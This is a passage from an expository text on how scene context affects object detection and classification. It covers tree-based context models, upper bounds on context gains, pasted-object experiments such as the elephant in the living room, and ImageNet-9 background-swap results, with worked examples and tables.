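The mutual information between two objects is a sum over the four combinations of present and absent, and it is zero if the objects are independent. The algorithm then picks the tree with the largest total mutual information, which also makes the training labels most probable. The probability of each child given its parent comes from counts over the training photographs.

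The algorithm grouped kitchen objects below "sink" and street objects below "building", although it was given no information about scenes. Links can also be negative, as with "floor", which separates indoor objects from outdoor ones because a picture with a floor seldom shows the sky.

### A worked example

In an example tree with three objects, "road" is the root and "car" and "sofa" are its children. Half of the training photographs show a road. Cars appear in 60% of the photographs with a road and 2% of those without one, while sofas appear in 2% of the photographs with a road and 60% of those without one. (The 2% for cars without a road comes from Choi and colleagues' photographs; the other numbers are invented.) If cars and sofas are otherwise unrelated, the mutual information is 0.34 bits between road and each of the other two objects, and 0.14 bits between car and sofa. The Chow-Liu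 algorithm therefore keeps the two links to "road".

In a new picture, the road detector gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a road, and the car and sofa detectors each give a weak ratio of 2. Overall, 31% of photographs contain a car, so without context the odds of a car are 0.31/0.69 × 2 = 0.9, a probability of 47%. The probability of a sofa is also 47%.

With the tree, the weak car evidence slightly favours a road and the weak sofa evidence counts equally against it, so the probability of a road stays at 90%. If there is a road, the odds of a car are 0.6/0.4 × 2 = 3, a probability of 75%. If there isn't, they are 0.02/0.98 × 2 = 0.04, a probability of 4%. Weighting these by the probability of a road gives 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 4% = 68%. The same calculation for the sofa gives 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 75% = 11%, so the probabilities of two equally strong detections have moved in opposite directions.

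Now suppose that someone really has left a sofa in the road, and that it is clear enough for a likelihood ratio of 20.

| Object | Weak sofa, no context | Weak sofa, with tree | Clear sofa, no context | Clear sofa, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 90% | 90% | 90% | 61% |
| Car | 47% | 68% | 47% | 47% |
| Sofa | 47% | 11% | 90% | 55% |

The tree lowers the probability of the real sofa from 90% to 55%. It also lowers the probability of the road, and the car loses the support it had gained. If the counts are right, these probabilities are correct, because sofas and roads appear together so rarely that one of the two detections is probably false.

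### Locations, gist and detector scores

The full model also has a location variable for each category. A small box can mean a small object or a distant one, so the model estimates distance by dividing an object's rough real height, such as 1.7 metres for a person or 1.5 for a car, by the fraction of the picture's height that its box fills. A person who fills half the height is at distance 1.7/0.5 = 3.4 on the model's scale, and one who fills a quarter is at 6.8. The model ignores horizontal position and describes vertical position and the logarithm of distance with bell curves. When both objects are present, the centres of the child's curves depend on the parent's location.

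The evidence comes from the gist, which changes the probability that each category is present, and from the detectors. Each detector window has a score, a position, and a hidden variable for whether the detection is correct. A correct window should lie near the expected location of its category, while a false one can be anywhere. If the category is absent, all its windows are false.

An object's presence and location depend on each other, so the program solves for them in turn. It first ignores positions and uses the gist and the scores to find the most probable set of objects and correct windows. It then uses these to work out where each category should be, and revises the set of objects using those positions. Three rounds take about half a second. In the last step, the program stops several detections of the same object from reinforcing one another through the tree.

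### SUN 09 and the gains

PASCAL was a poor test for a context model because more than half of its images contain a single category and the average object fills 20% of the picture. Choi and colleagues therefore built SUN 09, a set of 12,000 photographs with 152,000 labelled objects in more than 200 categories. One person did all the labelling over a year. A typical picture has about 14 objects from seven categories, and the average object covers 5% of the image. The collectors removed close-ups and pictures with white backgrounds, so the set suits context models by design.

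In the tree learned from PASCAL, 10 of the 19 links are negative, because most PASCAL pictures show only one kind of object. A cat in the picture mainly indicates that other kinds are absent. In the tree learned from SUN 09, only 25 of the 106 links are negative.

Choi and colleagues trained the tree model on 4,367 pictures and tested it on 4,317. Among the 3,757 test pictures with at least three categories, the three objects the model ranked most likely were all present in 38%, compared with 15% for the detectors alone. Average precision rose by 11.7 points for floors, 11.0 for refrigerators and 8.0 for beds, but the mean over all 107 categories rose only from 7.06 to 8.37. Earlier gains are harder to judge. Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues complained in 2009 that most experiments with context used home-grown datasets and often non-standard baselines.

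In one of the pictures, the tree model rejected a false truck detection in a kitchen. In another, a detected road led it to report a truck that wasn't there, which is the kind of error the worked example predicts.

### Turning the model round to find misplaced objects

A model of which objects usually appear together can also detect objects that are out of context. Choi and colleagues added a switch, hᵢ, to each object in the tree. When hᵢ is 1, the object depends on its parent as before, and when hᵢ is 0, the model ignores the parent and uses only the object's overall frequency and usual location. The context score C is the probability of the object's presence and location with the link to its parent, divided by their probability without it. If both settings of the switch are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the object is out of context is 1/(1 + C).

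Without location, C for the sofa on the road is 0.02/0.31 = 0.065, which gives a probability of 94%. For a car on the road, C is 0.6/0.31 = 1.9, which gives 34%.

The first test used 26 photographs of misplaced objects, with the true labels supplied by people. In 19 of them, the object with the lowest context score was a misplaced one. One failure involved a car in an abnormal position, because its box was close to the road's and a bell curve hardly penalises a small distance. Another failure was a picture that combined buildings, sand and sea in an odd way, but the training set had enough buildings on beaches to make the combination look ordinary.

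*Context Models and Out-of-context Objects*, a follow-up paper by Choi, Torralba and Willsky, added latent variables to the model to stand for things that nobody had labelled. The learning algorithm determined from the object counts how many there should be, which came to 26, and where to place them in the tree. Many of them corresponded to scenes, such as a kitchen, a living room or a street. This helps the model represent relations that involve more than a single pair of objects. For example, a sink makes a toilet more likely, but not if the sink is in a kitchen.

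The other change replaced the bell curves with support trees, which record what rests on what. For each pair of categories, the program counts how many training pictures contain both and in what share of those one supports the other. With true labels, the probability that an object is properly supported is that share multiplied by e^(−0.1d), where d is the distance in pixels from the bottom of the object to its support. Suppose that roads support cars in 80% of the pictures that contain both. A car that touches the road then has a 20% probability of being out of context. If it floats 10 pixels above the road, the probability rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.37, or about 70%. The program computes separate probabilities for violations of support and co-occurrence, and uses the larger one to determine whether the object is out of context and why.

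Choi and colleagues collected 209 photographs and kept the 161 in which a misplaced object belonged to one of the 107 categories. Given the true labels, the model ranked a misplaced object as the most unexpected in 118 of the 161 photographs (73%). The co-occurrence part and the support part each performed better alone than the older model, which used bell curves.

The new model made no difference to ordinary recognition. Average AP on SUN 09 was 8.37 with support trees, 8.37 with bell curves and 8.34 with the rescoring method of Felzenszwalb and colleagues. A rough model is enough for recognition because most pictures are ordinary, and context only has to push false detections below true ones. Finding a misplaced object depends on details that rarely affect that ranking, such as whether a car touches the road or hangs just above it.

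The task became much harder when the model had to work from detector outputs. In the 26-picture test, a misplaced object was among the two most suspicious candidates in only 10 pictures. On the larger set, most of the context models did no better than ranking objects by detector score. That ranking did fairly well because some photographers had made the odd object the centre of the picture. A model using only support relations did clearly better than the ranking, and adding co-occurrence made its results slightly worse.

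The underlying difficulty is that a real sofa on a road and a false "sofa" detection on a road can have the same score and the same context. Only better appearance evidence can separate them, and misplaced objects often provide worse evidence than usual. A car in a swimming pool, for instance, looks distorted. (Later researchers used similar consistency checks to detect images that an attacker had altered.)

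### What changed when networks absorbed context

Deep networks removed several limits of these models. The tree needed photographs with every object labelled, and it could use only the categories and relations its designers had chosen. It also could not help detect an object unless a detector had already proposed a window there. A deep network can learn from surroundings that nobody has labelled or named.

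The tree model stores its prior separately, so anyone can look up that a wall is present in 94% of the SUN 09 training pictures with a floor, compare that figure with the one for pictures from elsewhere, and replace it if it is wrong. Setting hᵢ to 0 shows what the model would predict about an object without its link to the parent. An ordinary network has no separate prior to look up and no link to turn off, so researchers usually estimate the influence of context by changing the picture and checking whether the label changes.

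Even the hand-built models did not completely separate context from appearance. The gist, for example, covers the whole picture, including the object being detected. In the 2010 tests, Choi and colleagues noticed that adding the gist could make the model worse at finding misplaced objects. A large object changes the picture's gist, which makes the object's presence look more normal.

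## How much context can improve a detector

Context carries a lot of information about an object, yet hand-built models such as the tree model usually improved detectors only slightly. Borji (2020) later found a similar contrast in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, which trained networks to name the object in a given box, using COCO's 80 categories. A network given only the surroundings, out to twice the size of the box, was right 69.7% of the time. One given only the object was right 86.7% of the time, and the best network given both reached 87.7%. Adding the surroundings therefore raised accuracy by only one percentage point on COCO, and not at all on PASCAL.

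### Early measurements

Wolf and Bileschi (2006), in *A Critical View of Context*, trained a program to use context alone to find places in street photographs that were likely to contain cars, pedestrians or bicycles. It worked well, but they concluded that context helped only slightly when the object was plainly visible.

*StreetScenes*, Bileschi's 2006 doctoral thesis, describes a detector that used context to discard unlikely locations, then passed the rest to an appearance classifier. The context classifier used colour, texture and position at 40 points around each location, along with labels for buildings, trees, roads and sky, though the labels added almost nothing to the colour and texture. The two classifiers together did slightly better than the appearance classifier alone, but Bileschi found it hard to justify the extra complexity.

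When Bileschi plotted the car candidates by their appearance and context scores, very few looked like a car but were in an unlikely place. Those are the only false detections that context can remove, and a better appearance classifier would leave even fewer. However, all the photographs showed streets, so the test included no easier cases for context, such as rejecting a "car" in a kitchen.

In *An Empirical Study of Context in Object Detection* (2009), Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues tested context on PASCAL, which has more varied scenes. They used the whole picture to predict whether an object was present, where it would be and how large it would look. Their cues included the gist of the scene, its rough three-dimensional layout, and the locations and keywords of similar pictures among 6 million Flickr photographs. Rescoring the detections with these predictions raised mean AP from 18.2 to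 19.4, and from 22.4 to 23.4 with a newer version of the same detector.

The results behind these averages varied widely by object class. With the older detector, AP for cats rose from 6.7 to 15.8, while AP for cows fell from 16.6 to 14.7 and for buses from 19.2 to 17.7. The detections that lost the most confidence were mostly of objects outside their usual setting.

A further step separated the object's pixels from the background inside each box, rescored the object and redrew the box. This raised mean AP to 22.0 for the older detector and 23.9 for the newer one. Divvala and colleagues count this step as context, but it relies mainly on the object's own pixels. In a separate breakdown by size, their method raised AP from 6.7 to 12.0 for small objects and from 9.3 to 9.7 for large ones. The Bayesian rule predicts this larger gain for small objects, because their appearance provides weaker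 evidence, though some of the gain probably came from the redrawn boxes.

Later methods had similar results. In *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017) collected results from 12 papers that reported AP for each category with and without context. In most of the papers, some categories improved markedly, some gained less than 2 points and some got worse. On PASCAL, most methods gained less than 2 points on most categories. But for every category, at least one method gained much more, so context apparently contained useful information for all of them.

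### How to find the largest possible gain

A small gain can mean that context has little to add or that the model used it badly. To tell these apart, Barnea and Ben-Shahar worked out how high AP could go if a system combined context with the detector's confidence in the best possible way. (They published a revised version of the paper in 2019.)

They treat context as a second score for each detection, which can be as simple as whether the picture contains another suitcase. They sort the detections into bins by confidence and context, then give every detection in a bin the same new score, the bin's ratio of true to false detections. Only the ranking of the bins matters, because AP depends only on the order of the scores.

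Suppose the test pictures contain 40 suitcases and the detector finds them all, along with 100 false ones:

| Bin | True detections | False detections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, context fits | 10 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Confident, context doesn't fit | 10 | 28 | 0.36 |
| Unsure, context fits | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Unsure, context doesn't fit | 10 | 60 | 0.17 |

Without context, the two confident bins are mixed together, and so are the two unsure ones. Precision is then 0.40, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.29 after 10, 20, 30 and 40 suitcases, for an AP of 35. Ranking the four bins in the order of the table changes the precisions to 0.83, 0.40, 0.43 and 0.29 and raises the AP to 49. Ranking them by ratio puts the third bin ahead of the second, which raises the precision after 20 suitcases to 20/32, or 0.63, and the AP to 54.

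No other order of these bins does better. If each of m bins holds t true detections, and the bin in place i holds fᵢ false ones, then

AP = (1/m) × Σ i·t / (i·t + f₁ + … + fᵢ)

Swapping two neighbouring bins changes only one term of the sum, the precision after the first of the two. That term is larger if the bin with fewer false detections comes first. The sum is therefore largest when the bins run from fewest false detections to most, because any other order can be improved by swapping neighbours. Every bin has the same number of true detections, so this is also the order of the ratios.

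The argument fails if the bins hold different numbers of true detections, as they usually do when context takes only yes-or-no values. Barnea and Ben-Shahar give an example of three bins with 277, 371 and 69 true detections and 16, 955 and 178 false ones. Ranking the bins by ratio gives an AP of 60.9, but swapping the last two gives 62.6. They also divided real detections into 10 bins and tried all 3.6 million orders for each category. Ranking by ratio was never more than 0.17 points below the best order.

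### The bounds for Faster R-CNN

Barnea and Ben-Shahar applied the method to Faster R-CNN, a detector widely used at the time, on 78 COCO categories. They tested whether another kind of object was in the picture and whether it was in a particular place relative to the detection. They also tested pairs of these conditions joined by "and" or "or". The information about the other objects came from the human labels, so it was more accurate than what a real system would have.

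| Category | Best relation | Largest possible gain in AP |
|---|---|---|
| Suitcase | Another suitcase in the picture | 5.5 |
| Hot dog | A person and another hot dog in the picture | 4.7 |
| Cat | A bowl or another cat in the picture | 1.6 |
| Zebra | Another zebra in one of two places beside it | 1.5 |

The largest possible gain was above 2 points for most categories. For 70% of them, the best relation used only co-occurrence, not the positions of the other objects.

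Because the method uses the correct answers, even a meaningless relation will seem to help a little. Barnea and Ben-Shahar checked this with random yes-or-no values, which gave much smaller gains. However, they averaged the random gains over 10 trials, while the figure for each category comes from the best of many relations. Picking the best inflates the result, so the true bounds are probably somewhat lower.

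The gains fell sharply when a box needed an IoU of 0.75 with the real object, instead of 0.5, to count as correct. At 0.75, the gains were close to those from random values, and pure co-occurrence was the best relation for only 45% of categories. On KITTI, a set of road scenes, the bounds for another detector, SSD, were low even at an IoU of 0.5: 0.7 points for cars, 1.8 for pedestrians and 1.6 for cyclists.

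### Why badly placed boxes limit the gain

Context can help show that a label is wrong, but it is little help in judging whether a box is in the right place. Suppose a detector draws two boxes on a suitcase in an airport, one around the whole case and one around its top third. Both boxes have the same travellers and other suitcases nearby, so context that raises the score of the good box will also raise the score of the bad one. The bad box counts as a false detection because its IoU is only 0.33.

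Barnea and Ben-Shahar tested this by taking equal numbers of confident true and false detections and finding the relation that best separated them. They did this separately for each type of error. Guessing would score 50%. The results on KITTI were:

| Type of false detection | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on background | 65% | 61% | 64% |
| Wrong category | 75% | 67% | 58% |
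| Right category, badly placed box | 57% | 55% | 54% |

On COCO, too, accuracy for badly placed boxes was not much above 50% for most categories. This explains why results are worse at a stricter overlap threshold. A box around the top 60% of a suitcase counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but as a false detection at 0.75, and context cannot help distinguish it from a better-placed box.

Pato, Negrinho and Aguiar (2019), in *Seeing without Looking*, trained a network to rescore detections from the labels, positions and confidences of all the detections in a picture, without using the pixels. Rescoring raised COCO AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, by 0.5 to 1 point. Some of the gain came from suppressing duplicates, such as "horse" and "zebra" boxes on the same animal.

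They also calculated how much perfect rescoring would improve detection. For one strong detector, Cascade R-CNN, AP would rise from 42.1 to 47.8 if the new scores only separated detections that matched an object from those that didn't. It would rise to 55.4 if the scores also reflected how well each box fitted its object. More than half of the possible gain therefore comes from scoring the fit of the boxes, and context provides little information about that.

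Borji concludes instead that classification errors matter more than badly placed boxes, but counts missed objects as classification errors. Rescoring cannot recover an object that has no box. For the detector FCOS on COCO, AP at a threshold of 0.5 was 62.6. Removing boxes that were on background or had the wrong category raised it to 69.6, and then correcting the badly placed boxes raised it to 80.8. So placement was the larger problem among errors that already had a box, although the size of each gain depends partly on the order of the corrections.

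### Why it is hard to learn that an object is unlikely

Context can also make detection worse if a model overestimates how strongly the context counts against an object. A companion paper, *Contextual Object Detection with a Few Relevant Neighbors* (Barnea and Ben-Shahar, 2017), rescored each detection using the one or two other detections most informative about it. The first version of this method lowered mean AP on PASCAL from 61.6 to 60.6 because it sometimes gave very low scores to confident, correct detections.

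Most objects are rare at any given place in a picture, so small errors in the prior have large effects. Suppose an object has a 2% chance of being at some location, and a neighbouring object lowers this to 1%. The detector's confidence should then fall from 80% to 66%. If the training counts put the lowered chance at 0.5% instead of 1%, confidence falls to about 50%.

Barnea and Ben-Shahar calculated that a model would need 127,095 examples of this relation to be 90% sure of getting the final probability within 10 points. That figure is very cautious because their formula doesn't account for estimates of rare events varying less than estimates of common ones. The usual normal approximation gives about 2,300. Even 2,300 examples is a lot for one arrangement of objects, and many pairs of COCO categories rarely appear together.

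Ignoring context whenever a small change in the prior would greatly change the result raised mean AP to 62.1, half a point above the original detector. This rule also protects some clearly visible objects in unusual places, because it discards context when the detector is confident about an object in an unlikely setting.

### What the bounds say about context as a prior

These results are consistent with context being a valuable prior. AP averages over many easily recognised objects, for which a prior matters little. AP also penalises badly placed boxes, though placement may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a picture contains a suitcase. Barnea and Ben-Shahar suggest training context models with a looser overlap threshold for such uses.

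The bounds also cover only one relation, or a pair of relations, between labelled objects. A system that combined many relations, or also used the type of scene, might do better.

More importantly, they measure what context adds to a detector that may already use it. If Faster R-CNN's confidence in a suitcase already reflects the airport around it, adding information about the airport again will help little, however much the detector relies on it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Divvala and colleagues also found small average gains with detectors that used only the pixels inside a window.

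Researchers still build explicit context modules, and Jamali and colleagues argue in their 2025 review that these make detectors more accurate. Removing context shows more directly how current detectors use it. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors this way, including Faster R-CNN and the recent RF-DETR and YOLO26. They took COCO pictures with one labelled object and replaced the background with a natural scene that contained no detectable objects.

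The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. AP changed much less, staying at 78% to 93% of its original level. Faster R-CNN had the largest rise in misses but kept 89% of its AP. The increases in misses are relative, so they may start from a low base. For example, a detector that missed 5 objects in 100 would miss about 16 after a 227% rise.

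These losses are much larger than the gains of about half a point that Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN got from separate context models. They suggest that current detectors already get substantial help from context, although the editing itself may have caused some of the losses.

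## Pictures with pasted objects or swapped backgrounds

Researchers can test how much a label depends on an object's surroundings by keeping the object's pixels fixed and changing everything else. They usually make a composite by cutting the object out of one photograph and pasting it into another. Two studies became models for this kind of work. In 2018 Rosenfeld and colleagues moved objects around within scenes to test detectors, and in 2020 Xiao and colleagues swapped the backgrounds behind objects to test classifiers. Their results are for networks of those years, and some newer networks do better.

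### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld and colleagues cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it into another, which showed a living room. They ran a detector on the edited picture many times, moving the elephant between runs. Their main detector was a version of Faster R-CNN with an AP of 43 on COCO, one of the best then available.

The detector made three kinds of error. It missed the elephant in several positions and labelled it "chair" in one. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* mentions "sheep" as another wrong label. The elephant also caused errors on objects it did not touch. The detector no longer found a cup and some books, and it relabelled a chair as "couch".

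To show that the living room was not a special case, Rosenfeld and colleagues paired COCO photographs at random, pasted an object from one into the other, and tested five detectors with average precision from 21 to 43. They moved the object in steps of 10 pixels, which gave about a thousand composites per pair. After they added a keyboard to a picture of hot dogs, the best detector labelled one partly covered hot dog both "sandwich" and "doughnut" and a small sign "book". They chose examples by the number of new labels that appeared, so the printed pictures show severe cases.

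### How often other detections changed

For 29 pictures, Rosenfeld and colleagues also measured how often the pasted object disturbed the rest of the scene. They ran the detector before and after pasting, then paired up the boxes that had the same label so as to make the total overlap as large as possible. The matching score is

S = (sum of the overlaps of the paired boxes) / max(boxes after pasting − 1, boxes before pasting)

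The 1 allows for a box around the pasted object. Suppose the detector finds a person, a chair, a television and a cup, and after pasting it finds an elephant and all of these except the cup. If the boxes for the person, chair and television overlap their original boxes by 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 2.7/4, or 0.675. A placement counts as "affected" if its score is below a chosen threshold, so this one is affected at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

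| Placements included | Affected at 0.5 | Affected at 0.95 | Affected at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| All, ignoring changes of label | 15.9% | 52.6% | 75.5% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 6.7% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 4.5% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

(The caption to these results describes the threshold differently, as the smallest overlap at which two boxes match. On that reading, a placement would be affected as soon as one object lost its match.)

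At the 0.5 threshold, one placement in five disturbed the other detections, but only 4.5% did when the pasted object covered nothing. Most of the disturbance came from covering other objects, which would make recognition harder for a person too. The 4.5% is still surprising, because the other objects were in full view both before and after the pasting. Even so, at the strictest threshold, more than three quarters of the placements that covered nothing left the other detections almost unchanged.

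The score measures only how much the pasted object worsens detection of other objects. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not report how often the detectors missed or misnamed the pasted object itself, although that is the error people usually remember from the study.

### What could have caused the errors

A context effect, in the strict sense, occurs when a detector gives the wrong label because it has learned what usually appears in such a scene. Rosenfeld and colleagues discuss several causes of detection errors, most of which would affect even a detector that had learned nothing about which objects go together.

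Occlusion is the simplest way a pasted object can cause recognition errors. A keyboard pasted over part of a hot dog leaves less of the hot dog visible, so there is less visual evidence to identify it by, as there would be with any other covering object.

The rule that deletes overlapping boxes can also spread errors. For example, when one person stands partly in front of another, the detector may keep the front person's box and delete the other. If a pasted elephant then hides the front person, that person's box may disappear and the deleted box may return. A chain of such changes could affect objects at some distance from the elephant.

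Feature interference is the mixing of outside pixels into an object's features, as with the cat that YOLOv3 labelled "zebra". YOLOv3 labelled the same cat "dog" when random noise surrounded it. Learned context doesn't easily explain this error, since dogs don't usually appear in random noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that interference causes most of the errors, and that the apparent effects of occlusion and context are special cases of it. John Tsotsos, one of the three researchers, told Quanta Magazine that by the top of a network every feature can interfere with every output. He argued that people who are confused by a scene look again at the part that matters, while these detectors process the picture once, in one direction.

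Pasting also creates abrupt edges around the object that never occur in ordinary photographs, and these may affect a network's output unpredictably. Moving an object by a few pixels can also change a convolutional network's output, because the network discards fine detail about position as it shrinks the image from layer to layer.

The remaining cause is learned context. Elephants are rare in living rooms, so a large grey shape there is more likely to be a chair than an elephant. To isolate this cause, an experimenter could replace the elephant with an armchair of the same size and outline. The armchair would hide the same things, cause the same box deletions and have the same rough edges, so any difference in errors between the two pictures would be better evidence of learned context.

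The study's most direct test copied an object to a second place in its own photograph. Errors still appeared in the four pictures shown, so they don't require an unfamiliar pairing of objects. Some of the wrong labels seem to reflect learned context. A cow's foot near a television was labelled a "remote", and the bottom of a plant near someone's hand was labelled a "handbag" or a "cup". Other errors don't fit this explanation, such as the kite and knife that the best detector reported after a bear was pasted into one picture.

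Borji tested newer detectors in 2020 and also found that they missed objects in incongruent surroundings. But the same detectors also drew many false boxes on pictures of a single object against a white background. A blank background doesn't suggest any particular label, so these errors seem to come from the unfamiliar kind of picture.

### ImageNet-9 and its variants

Xiao and colleagues separated these influences better by comparing composites with one another. They grouped ImageNet categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test pictures per class, each with one box around the object. They traced the object inside its box with GrabCut, an older algorithm, and removed bad outlines from the test set by hand. They then made seven altered versions of every picture.

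| Variant | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle over its box | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with copies of a strip of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Blacked out along its outline | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class |
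| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a picture of the next class in a fixed order |

They filled the box with plain copies of the background because a network trained to fill holes might reintroduce context. If a patch of a flower were missing, for example, the network might paint an insect there.

### The background gap

The background gap is a network's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both sets contain the same kind of cutting and pasting, so the editing should lower accuracy by about the same amount in both. The sets differ in whether the background fits the object's class.

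One of the study's networks, a ResNet-50, was trained on about four times as many pictures from the same nine classes. It scored 96.3% on the original pictures, 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 14.3 points between the two mixed sets. The 20.7-point gap between the originals and Mixed-Rand would overstate the effect of the background's class, because it includes the 6.4 points the network also lost on Mixed-Same.

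The network correctly classified 84.1% of objects shown on a black background. If black counts as neutral, a fitting background raised accuracy by 5.8 points and a random one lowered it by 8.5. These effects are only approximate because black backgrounds are themselves unusual. On Mixed-Next, where every background matched a wrong class, accuracy fell to 71.2%.

The gap between accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand was 13 to 22 points for the five networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on the whole of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues read the smaller gaps as less dependence on backgrounds, but the ImageNet version of ResNet-50 did hardly better with random backgrounds, scoring 76.3% on Mixed-Rand compared with 75.6% for the nine-class version. Its gap was only 6.0 points mainly because a fitting background helped it less, so it scored lower than the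 nine-class version on Mixed-Same, at 82.3%.

The reason for this is unclear. One idea was that a network has to look at the dog to tell 116 breeds apart. Xiao and colleagues tested this idea by splitting the nine classes into 144 finer ones, which reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. In another test, more training pictures raised accuracy on every variant but hardly changed the gap. Only training on randomised backgrounds nearly eliminated it.

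A network can't determine from a single Mixed-Rand picture that the background is random. As with the mice and stones, a correct prior for ordinary photographs would therefore also produce a gap whenever the object was hard to make out.

### How much of the accuracy comes from backgrounds

Networks trained only on the background variants named the object's class correctly in about 40% to 50% of the original pictures, compared with 11% for guessing. The backgrounds therefore carry a lot of information about the class. A little of that information comes from the object itself, because a filled-in box still shows its rough size and shape. A network trained on objects against black, which had no scenery to learn from, still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

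Xiao and colleagues also gave background-only pictures to networks trained in the usual way, to test whether ordinary networks use the information in backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes was right 43.6% of the time, so it had learned to use the background without being trained specifically to do so. The version trained on ImageNet was right only 17.8% of the time.

The estimate that a network needs the background to classify about 35% of test pictures correctly comes from a ResNet-50 trained on the smaller set of original pictures. In about 3% of pictures, the original background led this network to a wrong answer and a random one led it to the right answer, so the original background helped far more often than it hurt.

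The same network's scores indicate roughly how much editing may inflate the 35%. It scored 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. Of the 32 points lost between the originals and Mixed-Rand, 12 were already lost on Mixed-Same, where the background had the right class, so those must be due to editing or to the loss of details particular to the original scene. A random background can also mislead the network, so it may not have needed the original background to recognize some of these pictures. On black backgrounds, it scored 63.2%, almost 10 points better than on random ones.

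### The worst background for each object

The study's most quoted number comes from a search over many backgrounds. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network misname the object.

Such a search can give an alarming figure even when each attempt rarely works. Suppose every background has a 0.5% chance of fooling the network about a given object, independently of the others. After 415 backgrounds, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.995⁴¹⁵, or 87.5%. The error rate on a background picked at random would still be 0.5%. (Real backgrounds are far from equally dangerous. The most effective insect background made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the other objects, while most of them fooled it much less often.)

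Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, measured a weaker kind of worst case, in which backgrounds are chosen for whole categories and tested on networks that weren't used to choose them. Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO and scored every combination with 20 ImageNet classifiers. There are 40,320 ways to give each kind of object its own background. Li chose the one on which these classifiers did worst, then tested it with new photographs and other classifiers.

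Li excluded classifiers whose number of correct answers changed noticeably when an object was pasted back onto its own surroundings. The 14 classifiers in the final comparison averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing. Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused most of this 6.6-point drop.

In Li's results, the effect varied widely with the object and the background. Compared with a plain grey background, clouds lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 4 points, grass by 44 and buildings by 51. No background changed accuracy on dogs by much more than 2 points.

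The aeroplane results fit the idea of a learned prior, since most photographs of aeroplanes show sky. The truck results fit it less well, because trucks are about as rare in the sky as on the sea, yet they lost only half a point on sky and 21 on sea. Horses lost 9 points on grass, their usual setting, and only 3.5 on sky. Sky is smooth, much like the grey background used for comparison, so busy texture may cause some of the errors that people attribute to incongruous backgrounds.

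The same classes also tend to be vulnerable in different networks. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compared versions of CLIP on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds and found that classes that depended strongly on the background in one version usually did in the others. There were exceptions, including a class whose accuracy fell by 80% in one version and 20% in another. The overall pattern suggests that much of the dependence comes from the classes and the photographs people take of them.

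### Why better networks can use backgrounds more and suffer less

Xiao and colleagues found that ImageNet networks of 2020 that were more accurate on ordinary pictures also tended to be more accurate on backgrounds alone and to have a smaller background gap. MobileNet-v3, the weakest of the five in their main comparison, scored 15.7% on background-only pictures and had a gap of 13.6 points. DPN-92, the strongest, scored 20.6% and had a gap of 7.8 points. The trend was loose. For example, EfficientNet-b0 was much more accurate than MobileNet-v3 on ImageNet but less accurate on backgrounds alone.

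The two findings are compatible if better networks extract more evidence from every part of the picture. In a choice between two labels, a weak network might get odds of 10 to 1 for the right label from the object and 3 to 1 for the wrong label from a misleading background. The combined odds are 10 to 3 for the right label, a probability of 77%. A stronger network might get 100 to 1 from the object and 5 to 1 from the background. It extracts more evidence from the background, but its combined odds for the right label are still higher, at 20 to 1, a probability of 95%.

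Xiao and colleagues leave open whether networks need background signals to reach their reported accuracy or simply have a built-in tendency to pick them up. If it is only a tendency, training could remove it without much loss of accuracy.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ImageNet-9 to test newer networks. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) compared standard networks with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled pictures. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) tested three image encoders they had trained on about 92 million captioned pictures. They froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on top of it with ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs.

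The last column below divides the error rate on Mixed-Rand by the error rate on Mixed-Same.

| Network | Source | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, nine classes | Xiao and colleagues | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50, nine classes | Xiao and colleagues | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Xiao and colleagues | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
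| DPN-92, ImageNet | Xiao and colleagues | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-152 | Aniraj and colleagues | 92.1% | 87.4% | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| DINOv2, base size | Aniraj and colleagues | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| DINOv2, large size | Aniraj and colleagues | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 | 2.2 |
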